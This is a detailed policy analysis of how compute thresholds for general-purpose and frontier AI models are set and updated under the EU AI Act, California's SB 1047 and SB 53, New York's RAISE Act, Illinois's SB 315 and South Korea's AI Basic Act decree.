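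The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower compute threshold for identifying general-purpose models. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. These criteria are only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 operations is outside the definition if it can do little besides transcribe speech or play chess, and a model below 10^23 still counts if it is unusually general.

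The Commission derived the number from another recital, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose. It considers 10^23 typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data. The parameter formula shows how large that amount has to be:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

A billion-parameter model would have to be trained on about 17 trillion tokens to reach the guidelines' threshold of 10^23 operations. That is more than DeepSeek used for V3. Training the same model on 2 trillion tokens would take only 1.2 × 10^22 operations. Under the guidelines' indicative threshold, it would not be general-purpose, although one could argue from recital 98 that it is.

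The Commission had proposed a lower number in a public consultation that closed on 22 May 2025. It raised the number because its examples of models below 10^23 came from academic groups and non-profit organisations that had trained them only for research. The Commission published the final guidelines on 18 July, less than two months after the consultation closed, and neither Parliament nor the Council had a chance to veto the change. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so ignoring the number is risky for a company.

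The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. The European Commission considers such a company a provider in its own right if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

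DeepSeek's R1 shows that a modification can greatly improve a model while using far less than one third of the original training compute. Training V3 took about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, so a modification would have to use more than 1.1 × 10^24 to exceed one third. The later training that produced R1 took about 1.8 × 10^23, or 5 per cent of V3's total, assuming the chips performed as many operations per hour as in V3's pre-training. If another company had carried out that training, the rule would have indicated no significant change, despite the large improvement in mathematics and reasoning. The Commission could still find the change significant under the broader test.

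When a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the rule uses a fixed number. If the original has systemic risk, the modifier becomes a provider when the modification uses more than a third of 10^25 operations, or 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, the number is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22. If DeepSeek had kept V3's compute secret and made it impossible to estimate, R1's 1.8 × 10^23 operations would have been more than five times the lower number. The same modification could therefore bring new duties or none, depending on what the original developer had published.

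The Commission treats everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run as a single model, even if the products have different names. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 would be one model under this rule. Counting product launches therefore overstates the number of models above 10^25 FLOP. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until 2 August 2027, and the rule may give new releases built on their pre-training runs the same delay.

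The EU thus has three compute thresholds for general-purpose models, and the Commission can change two of them simply by revising its guidelines.

| Threshold | What it decides | Where it is | How the Commission can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Whether a model is probably general-purpose | Guidelines | New guidelines |
| A third of the original model's compute | Whether a modifier probably becomes a provider | Guidelines | New guidelines |
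| 10^25 | Whether the Act presumes systemic risk | Article 51(2) | Delegated act, which Parliament or Council can block |

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would also raise the fixed threshold for modifiers of systemic-risk models from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25, unless the Commission rewrote that part of the guidelines.

### The case for 10^26

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, assembled a pool of 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 to advise on these classifications. The study by Erben and colleagues is one of six that resulted and carries a notice that it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

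According to the study, better algorithms favour a lower threshold, while society's adaptation and the regulator's limited staff favour a higher one. It finds no scientifically correct number and acknowledges that 10^25 may be reasonable if the aim is to cover a broad range of models. But it recommends 10^26, because 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

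The argument from capacity depends on how many models there will be, and the study's forecast is very uncertain. It projects the cumulative number of models above 10^25 FLOP for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026, and its intervals across those dates range from 25 to 2,007. A regulator could probably oversee 25 models but not 2,007.

Even the lowest figure, however, is above the study's target of 10 to 20 models selected by the threshold. Anyone who accepts that target therefore has reason to raise the threshold even if the lowest forecast is right. The study leaves the exact number to a later analysis of the market and of the regulator's staff. The Commission's practice of counting one model per pre-training run might also reduce the total.

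A tenfold increase in the threshold wouldn't be enough for long. If 10^25 covered too many models in mid-2025, then at the usual growth rate 10^26 could also cover too many by early 2027. The study predicts this, so it gives as much attention to how the number is updated as to the number itself.

For models between 10^25 and 10^26, such as Llama 3.1 405B, the change would reverse the burden of proof. Under the present threshold, the provider has to report the model and explain why it should be exempt. At 10^26, the Commission would have to identify the model and justify designating it. Erben and colleagues rely on designation to catch efficient models below the threshold, and would lower the number only as a last resort. Their plan would spare the Commission from assessing harmless models, but the Commission would have to watch a larger group of models that providers don't have to report.

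The study names two developments that could undermine its approach. The one it considers more pressing is that algorithmic efficiency might improve faster than training compute grows, in which case the number might have to fall. The other is that developers might stop making larger base models and instead improve existing ones with post-training that uses little compute. The study says this would invalidate compute-based governance entirely, but finds no sign of it. That finding is less reassuring given R1's gains from post-training and Epoch AI's later judgement that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although neither establishes that base models have stopped growing.

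### Three methods of updating

Erben and colleagues consider updating the threshold through an automatic formula, reviews at fixed intervals or continuous assessment by a permanent body. Their example formula would keep the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

If that run used 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25, and the law would cover Llama 3.1 405B. If another company then announced a run of 5 × 10^26, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^25 and the law would no longer cover Llama. The formula would produce the 10^26 that the study recommends only if the largest known run reached 10^27.

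A model that sets the compute record would stay covered until somebody trained one with ten times as much compute, which would take about 17 to 20 months at the usual growth rate. A model with a fifth of the record compute would drop out once the record doubled, after only five or six months. That leaves little time for a serious risk assessment, and people may keep using the model for years afterwards.

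The formula also relies on the record being "known", but companies often keep their compute secret, and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of two. If the record were an estimated 5 × 10^26, the true threshold could be between 2.5 × 10^25 and 10^26. Llama would be covered at the lower end and exempt at the upper. The study warns that leading companies might time their disclosures to influence the number. A company might announce a very large run to exempt its own smaller models, or withhold the announcement to keep its competitors' models covered. A threshold tied to the general trend would depend less on any one announcement.

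Replacing the number with a formula might also exceed the Commission's legal power. Article 51(3) allows the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act, and either Parliament or the Council can veto each amendment. If a delegated act introduced a formula, the threshold would later change without any new act for them to veto.

Reviews at fixed intervals would let officials consider evidence that a formula leaves out. The study proposes that they look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, what is known about algorithmic efficiency, and how risky the covered models have proved in tests. To keep coverage steady between reviews six months apart, officials would set the threshold to allow for training compute roughly doubling. They could also publish a projected range for later thresholds, so that a company planning a training run of two to six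 months would know what to expect. However, companies could time their projects around the reviews, and a breakthrough might come just after one.

Continuous assessment avoids the wait because a permanent body, such as the Commission's AI Office, would follow the evidence and propose a change whenever one seemed justified. That body would also build expertise that a committee meeting only occasionally lacks. But this approach would require more staff and give companies less warning of a change. The study suggests a minimum period between changes to provide some stability, with an emergency procedure for unexpected breakthroughs.

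The study's recommendations aren't entirely consistent. Its summary recommends reviews twice a year, but a later chapter tentatively favours continuous assessment, which the study's reply to Sara Hooker's criticism presents as an alternative to fixed intervals. The summary also describes a combination, in which the AI Office monitors developments between reviews and can call an extra one. This combination would fit the Act best, because Article 51(3) already requires a change whenever one is necessary and lacks only a deadline for considering whether a change is needed.

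Article 97 limits how often such reviews could lead to a new number. If Parliament or the Council used the full six months to object, one change would enter into force just as the next review was due. Two changes a year are possible only if neither institution extends its objection period and the Commission drafts quickly. One change a year seems more realistic, with an interim review that usually leaves the number unchanged.

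### The dispute over the number, 2025–2026

The Commission was already discussing a change when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that France and Germany had pressed for a higher number to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about AI risk, supported a revision for other reasons and also wanted a rebuttal mechanism, although Article 52 already provides a basic one. The Commission planned to inform member states of its intentions at a European AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025.

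A government and an expert could agree that the existing number is outdated and still disagree about the new one. A government that wants relief for its own companies can support any increase large enough to exempt them. An expert who wants the law to focus on dangerous models needs some assurance that models below the new number are safe, or that the Commission will designate the ones that aren't.

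Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* on 9 April that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, despite requests from experts and governments. He expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months. The rules were due to become enforceable in August 2026, with a threshold that reflected the technology of late 2023.

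The EU legislature could also have changed the threshold. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026. Among many other changes, it relaxed a duty on companies to train their staff in the use of AI and banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. It left Article 51 unchanged. Its amendments to Article 97 gave the Commission delegated powers on other subjects and did not affect the power over the threshold. This matched the Commission's preference, which MLex had reported a year earlier, to keep the threshold separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law.

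The omnibus therefore neither updated the number nor made it harder to update. The Commission still had its duty under Article 51(3) and a procedure that could produce a new threshold within months. Most of the delay up to that point came from deciding whether to start the procedure, which the Act leaves to the Commission's judgement.

The size of a possible correction depends on the threshold's purpose. If the threshold had tracked the largest training runs, which grow four- to fivefold a year, it would have risen from 10^25 in late 2023 to between 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 by mid-2026, several times the number that the study recommended. If it had tracked the compute needed for a constant level of ability, which Ho and colleagues estimate falls sixfold a year, it would have dropped to 1.1 × 10^23 over the same period, barely above the Commission's line for general-purpose models of any kind.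 Both figures are extrapolations from uncertain rates.

The Commission has reasons to wait before raising the threshold. Companies can plan around a number that doesn't change, and providers of less capable models can use the rebuttal procedure. Keeping 10^25 also ensures that the Commission hears about models it might otherwise have to find itself. Raising the threshold just before enforcement began would have been awkward, when officials had little experience of testing the models it covers. But these advantages depend on the Commission having enough staff to read the notices and decide the rebuttals, and there will be more of both the longer the threshold stays the same.

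## California: from an agency's power to set the number to a yearly report

In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold but has no deadline for considering a change. In California, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the threshold every year and send its first report by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change the threshold. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency reset it by regulation. The legislature passed that bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

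### SB 1047's compute test and cost test

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), placed duties on the developers of "covered models". Until the end of 2026, the term meant models whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers had to calculate the cost using average market prices for cloud computing, so a company that could train more cheaply on its own chips couldn't use its lower costs to fall below the $100 million threshold. The bill also treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

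Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and build the means to shut it down completely. From 2026, the developer would also have needed yearly outside audits. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that no existing model was large enough to be covered. The largest known training run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, had used an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations, and the firm expected models to pass 10^26 within a year.

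From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set both compute numbers in yearly regulations, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency issued no regulation, the original numbers would have stayed in force. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, pointed out that the agency could not have changed the dollar amounts. Those would have risen only with inflation.

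The fixed cost test greatly weakened the agency's power to change the compute number, because a model had to pass both tests to be covered. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, the cost test's $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same money would have bought about 2.9 × 10^26 by 2026, leaving inflation aside. If the agency had lowered the compute number to 10^25, a typical model of that size would still have cost far too little to be covered. The lower number would have caught only developers who paid unusually high costs per operation, because of old chips or poor utilisation. The agency could therefore have covered fewer models by raising the number, but lowering it would hardly have covered any more. DeepSeek-V3, with a reported training cost of $5.6 million, would have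 been outside the bill whatever number the agency chose.

An earlier version of the bill covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Because this clause referred to a fixed level of ability, it would have reached smaller training runs as methods improved. In amendments of 5 June 2024, the California Legislature deleted the clause and added the $100 million test, which exempted any model that became cheap to train. Transformer later suggested reviving the deleted clause.

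### The veto and the working group

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a September 2025 hearing, quotes much of Newsom's veto message. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the vetoed bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large model performed them.

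Newsom's first objection was that compute thresholds miss dangerous models, which is the more serious of the two usual complaints about them. DeepSeek released V3 about three months after he made it. The agency could not have satisfied him by choosing a better compute number, because a law for small but dangerous models needs some measure of ability, and a law for risky uses has to look at deployment.

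Newsom then convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their March 2025 draft, as quoted by the law firm BCLP, called for thresholds that were "flexible and readily updated". The final report in June said policymakers should also be able to replace the metric as well as change its value. Much like Heim and Koessler, the group thought that training compute, if lawmakers use it at all, probably works best as a first filter that is easy to apply.

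### Who counts under SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The enacted text, as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

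The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and uses another 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning before release. The total is 9.5 × 10^25, just under the threshold. If the company uses a further 10^25 to improve the model a year later, the total becomes 1.05 × 10^26 and the improved version is a frontier model. The rule on counting later training is in the text of SB 53, whereas the EU AI Act left the question to a recital and to guidance.

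SB 53 is less clear about companies that modify another developer's model. The modified model may exceed 10^26 operations because of the original training run, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model. On the natural reading, a company that uses 5 × 10^25 operations to improve another company's open model is not a frontier developer. SB 1047 would have covered that company if the original was a covered model, and the EU guidelines might treat it as a provider. SB 53 therefore counts compute more strictly for a developer's own models but covers fewer companies that modify other developers' models.

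SB 53 also defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the Office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Breaking these rules can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

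The act does little about Newsom's first objection, since it doesn't cover a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however dangerous the model may be. The legislature acknowledged this in its findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 did, so it also gives the public less reason to feel secure, which may answer the governor better than anything in the definitions.

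Legislators chose to keep the number at 10^26 in SB 53. Assuming the usual growth rate, the largest training runs grew about fivefold between the passage of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53, so the same threshold would cover developers further behind the leaders in 2025 than it would have a year earlier.

### The Attorney General's power and its removal

For part of 2025, SB 53 included a provision letting California's Attorney General change the bill's scope. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, the bill then applied to a "large developer", defined as anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General would have defined the term by regulation, with yearly updates. The old definition would have stayed in force until the first regulation.

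This power was broader than the one in SB 1047. The Attorney General could have replaced compute with a test based on capabilities or money, without a board's approval. The committee gave two reasons for such flexibility: the compute needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm may fall as training becomes more efficient, and compute may stop being the best proxy for that harm.

But any new definition could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General concluded that poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, he had to report this promptly to the legislature with a proposal. Even under this version, he could not regulate them until the legislature passed a new law.

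Amendments of 5 September removed the Attorney General's power and gave the Department of Technology an advisory role instead. The committee's September analysis lists this among about a dozen changes that narrowed the bill, including dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The only reason it gives for the changes is "To address opposition concerns". It doesn't say who had objected to the Attorney General's power or on what grounds. The analysis also prints a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, but the letter responds to the amended bill and raises other complaints, such as the bill's focus on company size.

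The objection may have been that the Attorney General enforces SB 53 in court, so under the July version the same official would have decided which companies the law covered and then sued those that broke it. A company might reasonably prefer to leave the first decision to a slow-moving legislature. This is an inference, and the legislature had little time to discuss the change. The committee heard the bill six days after it was amended and noted that some advocates might not have been able to update their positions.

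| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts from 2027 | Government Operations Agency, with a board's approval | Attorney General | Department of Technology |
| What they issue each year | A regulation | A regulation | Recommendations to the legislature |
| What it can cover | The compute numbers | The whole definition of a large developer | All three definitions, including the revenue test |
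| If nobody acts | The number stays at 10^26 | The number stays at 10^26 | The number stays at 10^26 |

### What the Department must weigh

The Department of Technology mainly approves and oversees the state government's own computer projects. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, reproduced by Public.Law, now also requires it to assess recent evidence each year and recommend any changes to the act's three main definitions.

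The section gives each definition a purpose. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources. California's number should therefore rise as the leading developers' training runs grow. The EU's Article 51 leaves partly open whether its number should do the same or track a constant level of ability. The law firm Orrick warns in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that more and more models could cross 10^26, and presents the yearly review as the remedy.

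The committee's argument about efficiency is instead a reason to lower the number. The committee repeated the argument in September to support the Department's role, although the text it was explaining directs the Department towards the frontier. The Department could satisfy both the argument and the text by recommending a different measure, and the committee says the Department may propose criteria based on a model's capabilities.

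The first of five considerations that guide the recommendations is what other authorities do. The Department must take into account similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, regulations or guidance. It must also align with a definition in federal law or regulation as far as this fits the act's purposes. If Congress adopted 10^27, the Department would presumably have to recommend that figure unless it defeated the purpose of the act. The Department has no duty to align with the EU's 10^25 and at most has to consider it. The closest federal threshold, in Executive Order 14110, is no longer in force.

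Second, the Department has to consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. These groups are likely to disagree, and the section sets no rule for weighing their input. A company slightly above 10^26 would gain from a higher number, while a company far above it might prefer its smaller competitors to stay covered.

The remaining three criteria match the tests that Heim and Koessler use in favour of compute. Developers should be able to tell before training or deployment whether the law will cover them, the determination should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. The revenue test can also be applied early, because a company knows last year's revenue when it starts a training run. Heim and Koessler rate capability evaluations below compute on all three, so although the Department may recommend a capability test, three of its five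 criteria count against one.

The list covers the practical qualities a definition should have, but oddly it has no separate criterion for how well the definition identifies dangerous models, which is the definition's purpose. The Department can consider this under its general duty to assess evidence relevant to the act's purposes. An official who followed the list closely would probably keep training compute as the measure and raise the number.

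### The consultation and the report

The California Department of Technology collected input for its first report through an online form, with separate fields for the three definitions. Anyone could respond, as an individual or for an organisation, and the Department said it would review only responses received before 1 June 2026. It reserved the right to publish all responses with the respondents' names.

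The Department also told respondents to leave out confidential and proprietary information. That is sensible because the answers may become public, but it excludes the most useful evidence. The Department needs training-compute figures to know how many models are above 10^26 and how far above it the largest are, and most leading developers keep those figures secret. Unless companies disclose them in some other way, the Department will have to rely on outside estimates.

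The state keeps a register of the reports that agencies owe the legislature. Its entry for this one, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed due dates on 1 January of every year from 2027 to 2039. On 7 August 2026, the entry showed no report filed. The first deadline was still nearly five months away, so it is too early to judge the mechanism by its results.

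### From a recommendation to a law

A recommendation in the Department's report changes the definition only if a legislator puts it into a bill, both houses pass the bill and the governor signs it. Under the California Constitution, an ordinary statute passed in a regular session takes effect on 1 January of a following year. If the Department reports on 1 January 2027 and the legislature passes a bill that year, the new definition applies from 1 January 2028. SB 53 followed this timetable. It was introduced on 7 January 2025, Newsom signed it nearly nine months later, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

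The legislature could act faster by passing an urgency statute, which takes effect as soon as it becomes law but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. The state constitution also normally prevents a committee from hearing a bill until the thirty-first day after its introduction, so a bill introduced in the first week of January 2027 could become law in February at the earliest. The legislature could save a few weeks by waiving the waiting period, which takes a three-quarters vote, or by amending a bill already introduced in December. A two-thirds vote is achievable, since the Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none. But legislators would have to agree that a definition was urgent and quickly decide what it should be.

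January 2028 is the more realistic date, and the Department's second report is due then too. By then, the evidence from the consultation will be at least 19 months old. If the largest training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, they will be about 9 to 13 times larger than in June 2026, and a threshold that suited mid-2026 would be about ten times too low when it took effect. The legislature could allow for this by choosing a higher number than the 2026 evidence supports, or by writing a schedule of increases into the law.

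SB 53 requires only a report by 1 January 2027, the date by which SB 1047 would have required the agency's first regulation. The change therefore delays any new threshold by about a year, even if the legislature accepts everything the Department recommends.

### Whether the legislature should decide

The best reason for leaving the decision to the legislature is that the definitions determine who has to obey the law. Raising the number to 10^27 could release most of the companies now covered, and lowering it to 10^25 could bring in many that nobody had in mind in 2025. Elected legislators should arguably answer for a change of that size, and they can adjust the duties at the same time. A small company with an efficient model may need different rules from a company with billions in revenue, and neither the Attorney General nor the Department could have written those rules.

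A delay in raising the number also does limited harm. If 10^26 operations covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, their developers have to publish short reports and disclose serious incidents, but the expensive duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

The yearly report gives the legislature a regular public statement of whether the number still makes sense, which the EU institutions lack. If the Department recommends a change and the legislature ignores it, the public can at least see that.

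The legislature can easily ignore the report, however. Section 22757.14 does not require it to hold a hearing, vote or reply, and no new number takes effect by default. *California's SB 53*, an explanation of the act by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy think tank, says that the mechanism "offers definitional adaptability" but notes that the legislature must adopt any update. That description seems generous, because the legislature could already amend its own laws, and SB 53 adds only advice due by a set date each year.

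A bill to update the number would also let legislators amend the rest of the act. Companies that disliked the reporting duties could try to weaken them in the same bill, and the act's supporters might prefer an outdated threshold to that risk. Even a purely technical correction could change a lot in the last weeks of a session, as the September amendments show, and the governor could veto the result.

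Expertise is another difficulty. Both committee analyses at one point describe 10^26 as a number of operations per second, although the bills refer to a total number of operations. Reaching that speed would take about a hundred billion Nvidia H100 chips. The mistake did no harm because the bills had the right wording, but it suggests that legislators will depend heavily on the Department for technical details.

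The harm from delay is greatest when a dangerous model falls below the threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model without changing the number, but SB 53 gives no one in California that power. The July version of the bill required the Attorney General to warn the legislature if smaller developers began to pose a substantial risk. The enacted law contains only a finding that more legislation may be needed, and it doesn't expressly require any official to say when it is. The Department could include a warning in its yearly report, but it is instructed to keep the definitions aimed at the frontier. Even if it included a warning in January 2027, the developer of a model like DeepSeek-V3 would probably have no duties under the act until 2028.

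## New York, Illinois and South Korea: other rules for changing the number

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, and South Korea chose the same number, 10^26 operations. In New York and Illinois, only the legislature can change the number, and officials have no specific duty to review it, unlike in California. South Korea's government can change it by decree, which takes about two months.

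### New York's two versions

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill defined a frontier model much as SB 1047 had, as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It applied only to "large developers", meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models.

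The bill also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million, regardless of how many operations it used. DeepSeek put the training cost of V3 at $5.6 million, so a model that cost as much and was distilled from a frontier model would just have qualified. But the bill placed duties only on large developers, and a start-up that had spent $5.6 million in total would have been far from qualifying as one. The rule would mostly have covered the smaller models that leading companies distil from their own flagship models.

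Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, although she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed changes with the legislature, which she signed on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amending act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) replaced the original text with one modelled on SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

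The new text keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the cost tests. It adopts California's rule on counting later training and, like California's law, imposes the full set of duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that the New York law's scope is identical to California's, except that it requires a connection to New York and exempts academic research.

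The amendment also removed the distillation rule, the only one in the three states' laws. If a company now uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model on a frontier model's answers, only those operations count and the law doesn't apply. This is a loss, even though the old rule would have missed most small companies that used distillation.

### What New York's new office can change

An office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, will administer the act. The office can adopt rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking power as broad, and it is broad over developers' duties. But the legislature wrote the 10^26 threshold into the act itself, so a rule raising it to 10^27 would contradict the act, and a court would probably strike it down.

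The office might still affect which models the act covers by making rules on how to count training compute. The act includes "other material modifications" in the total without defining them, and it doesn't mention synthetic data or abandoned experiments. A model at 9.5 × 10^25 operations on a narrow count could be above the threshold on a broad one.

From 1 January 2028, the office must also send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report that includes recommended updates to the act, "if any". Unlike California's Department of Technology, New York's office could complete its report without mentioning the threshold.

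New York's office may have better evidence than California's Department, however. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement containing whatever information the office requires, and the office could presumably ask for training-compute figures, whereas California's Department told respondents to leave out confidential information. The filings would help the office decide whether to raise the number, but would be much less useful for deciding whether to lower it, because a company whose models are all below 10^26 doesn't have to file.

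### Illinois: a fixed definition and a late report

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to use the same template. SB 315, enacted as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations and for a large frontier developer at $500 million in revenue. It gives no agency the power to change either number, so any change would require a new act.

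The nearest thing to such a power is that the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security can designate a federal law as equivalent if it requires comparable incident reports and independent audits. A developer can then comply with the Illinois act by following the federal law. The designation doesn't change which models count as frontier models. If the federal law applied only from 10^27 operations, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 would still be a frontier model in Illinois.

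Illinois legislators had considered a stronger review. An earlier bill of the same name, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), or SB 3312, would have required the state's technology department to review all three definitions every year from 2028, using California's criteria. The bill followed SB 53 so closely that one clause still referred to reporting incidents to "the State of California". SB 315 has no such section. It requires the emergency agency to produce a yearly report with recommended updates, "if any". The first report is due on 1 January 2029, two years after the act takes effect.

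Illinois therefore has the slowest review of the three states, although its duties are in one respect the strictest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the act the first in the United States to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits begin in 2028, so the agency should have some results to use in its first report.

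### South Korea: a number set by decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT drafts the decree, and the president issues it after the cabinet has considered it, without a vote in the National Assembly. According to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, AI systems whose cumulative compute exceeds the threshold must have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks, and a system for responding to safety incidents. The act and the decree both took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

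Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reported that the draft decree sets two conditions. A system must have been trained with at least 10^26 operations, and it must meet criteria published in an official notice. The ministry cited the same American figure as one reason for its choice. MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reported that the government would finalise the decree largely as drafted.

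Lawyers interpret the relation between the two conditions differently. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the drafts as covering systems above 10^26 "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". Officials could then add a small but dangerous model, much as the European Commission can. In the Chambers and Partners reading, the criteria can only exempt models above the number. This second reading is more likely to be right, because it follows the decree's definition more closely and because, as Baker Botts explains, notices rank below the decree. If it is right, the government would have to amend the decree to cover a smaller model.

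It can do that quickly. The ministry announced the original draft on 12 November 2025 and took comments for 40 days, as Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* reported. The decree took effect 71 days after the announcement. The ministry announced an amendment on 21 May 2026 and planned to bring it into force on 21 July, according to *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a bulletin from the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim. The amendment covered public procurement and people who have difficulty using AI, among other subjects, but an amendment to the number could presumably follow the same timetable. At the usual growth rate, the largest training runs grow by about 30 per cent in two months. In the EU, the standard objection period for a delegated act alone takes three months.

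The ministry has been slower with the rules on what companies above the number must do. Its notice on carrying out the safety duties was still a draft on 24 August 2026, seven months after the act took effect. BSA, a software industry association, asked the ministry in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026) to postpone the notice until it had finished revising the act.

Critics also objected to how few systems the duties cover. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) reports that civil society called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry thought it would harm competitiveness. The government can respond to either side by decree without waiting for the legislature, so political pressure could change the number as easily as new evidence could.

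### One model under the three laws

Suppose a company with $600 million in yearly revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and offers it in all three places.

| | New York, as amended | Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute number | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | At least 10^26 |
| Other test | Revenue above $500 million, for the full duties | Revenue above $500 million, for the full duties | Criteria in an official notice |
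| Where the number is | Statute | Statute | Presidential decree |
| Who can change it | Legislature | Legislature | Government, by a new decree |
| Official advice on changes | Yearly from 2028, if any | Yearly from 2029, if any | Public comments on a draft decree |
| The example | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, if both conditions apply |

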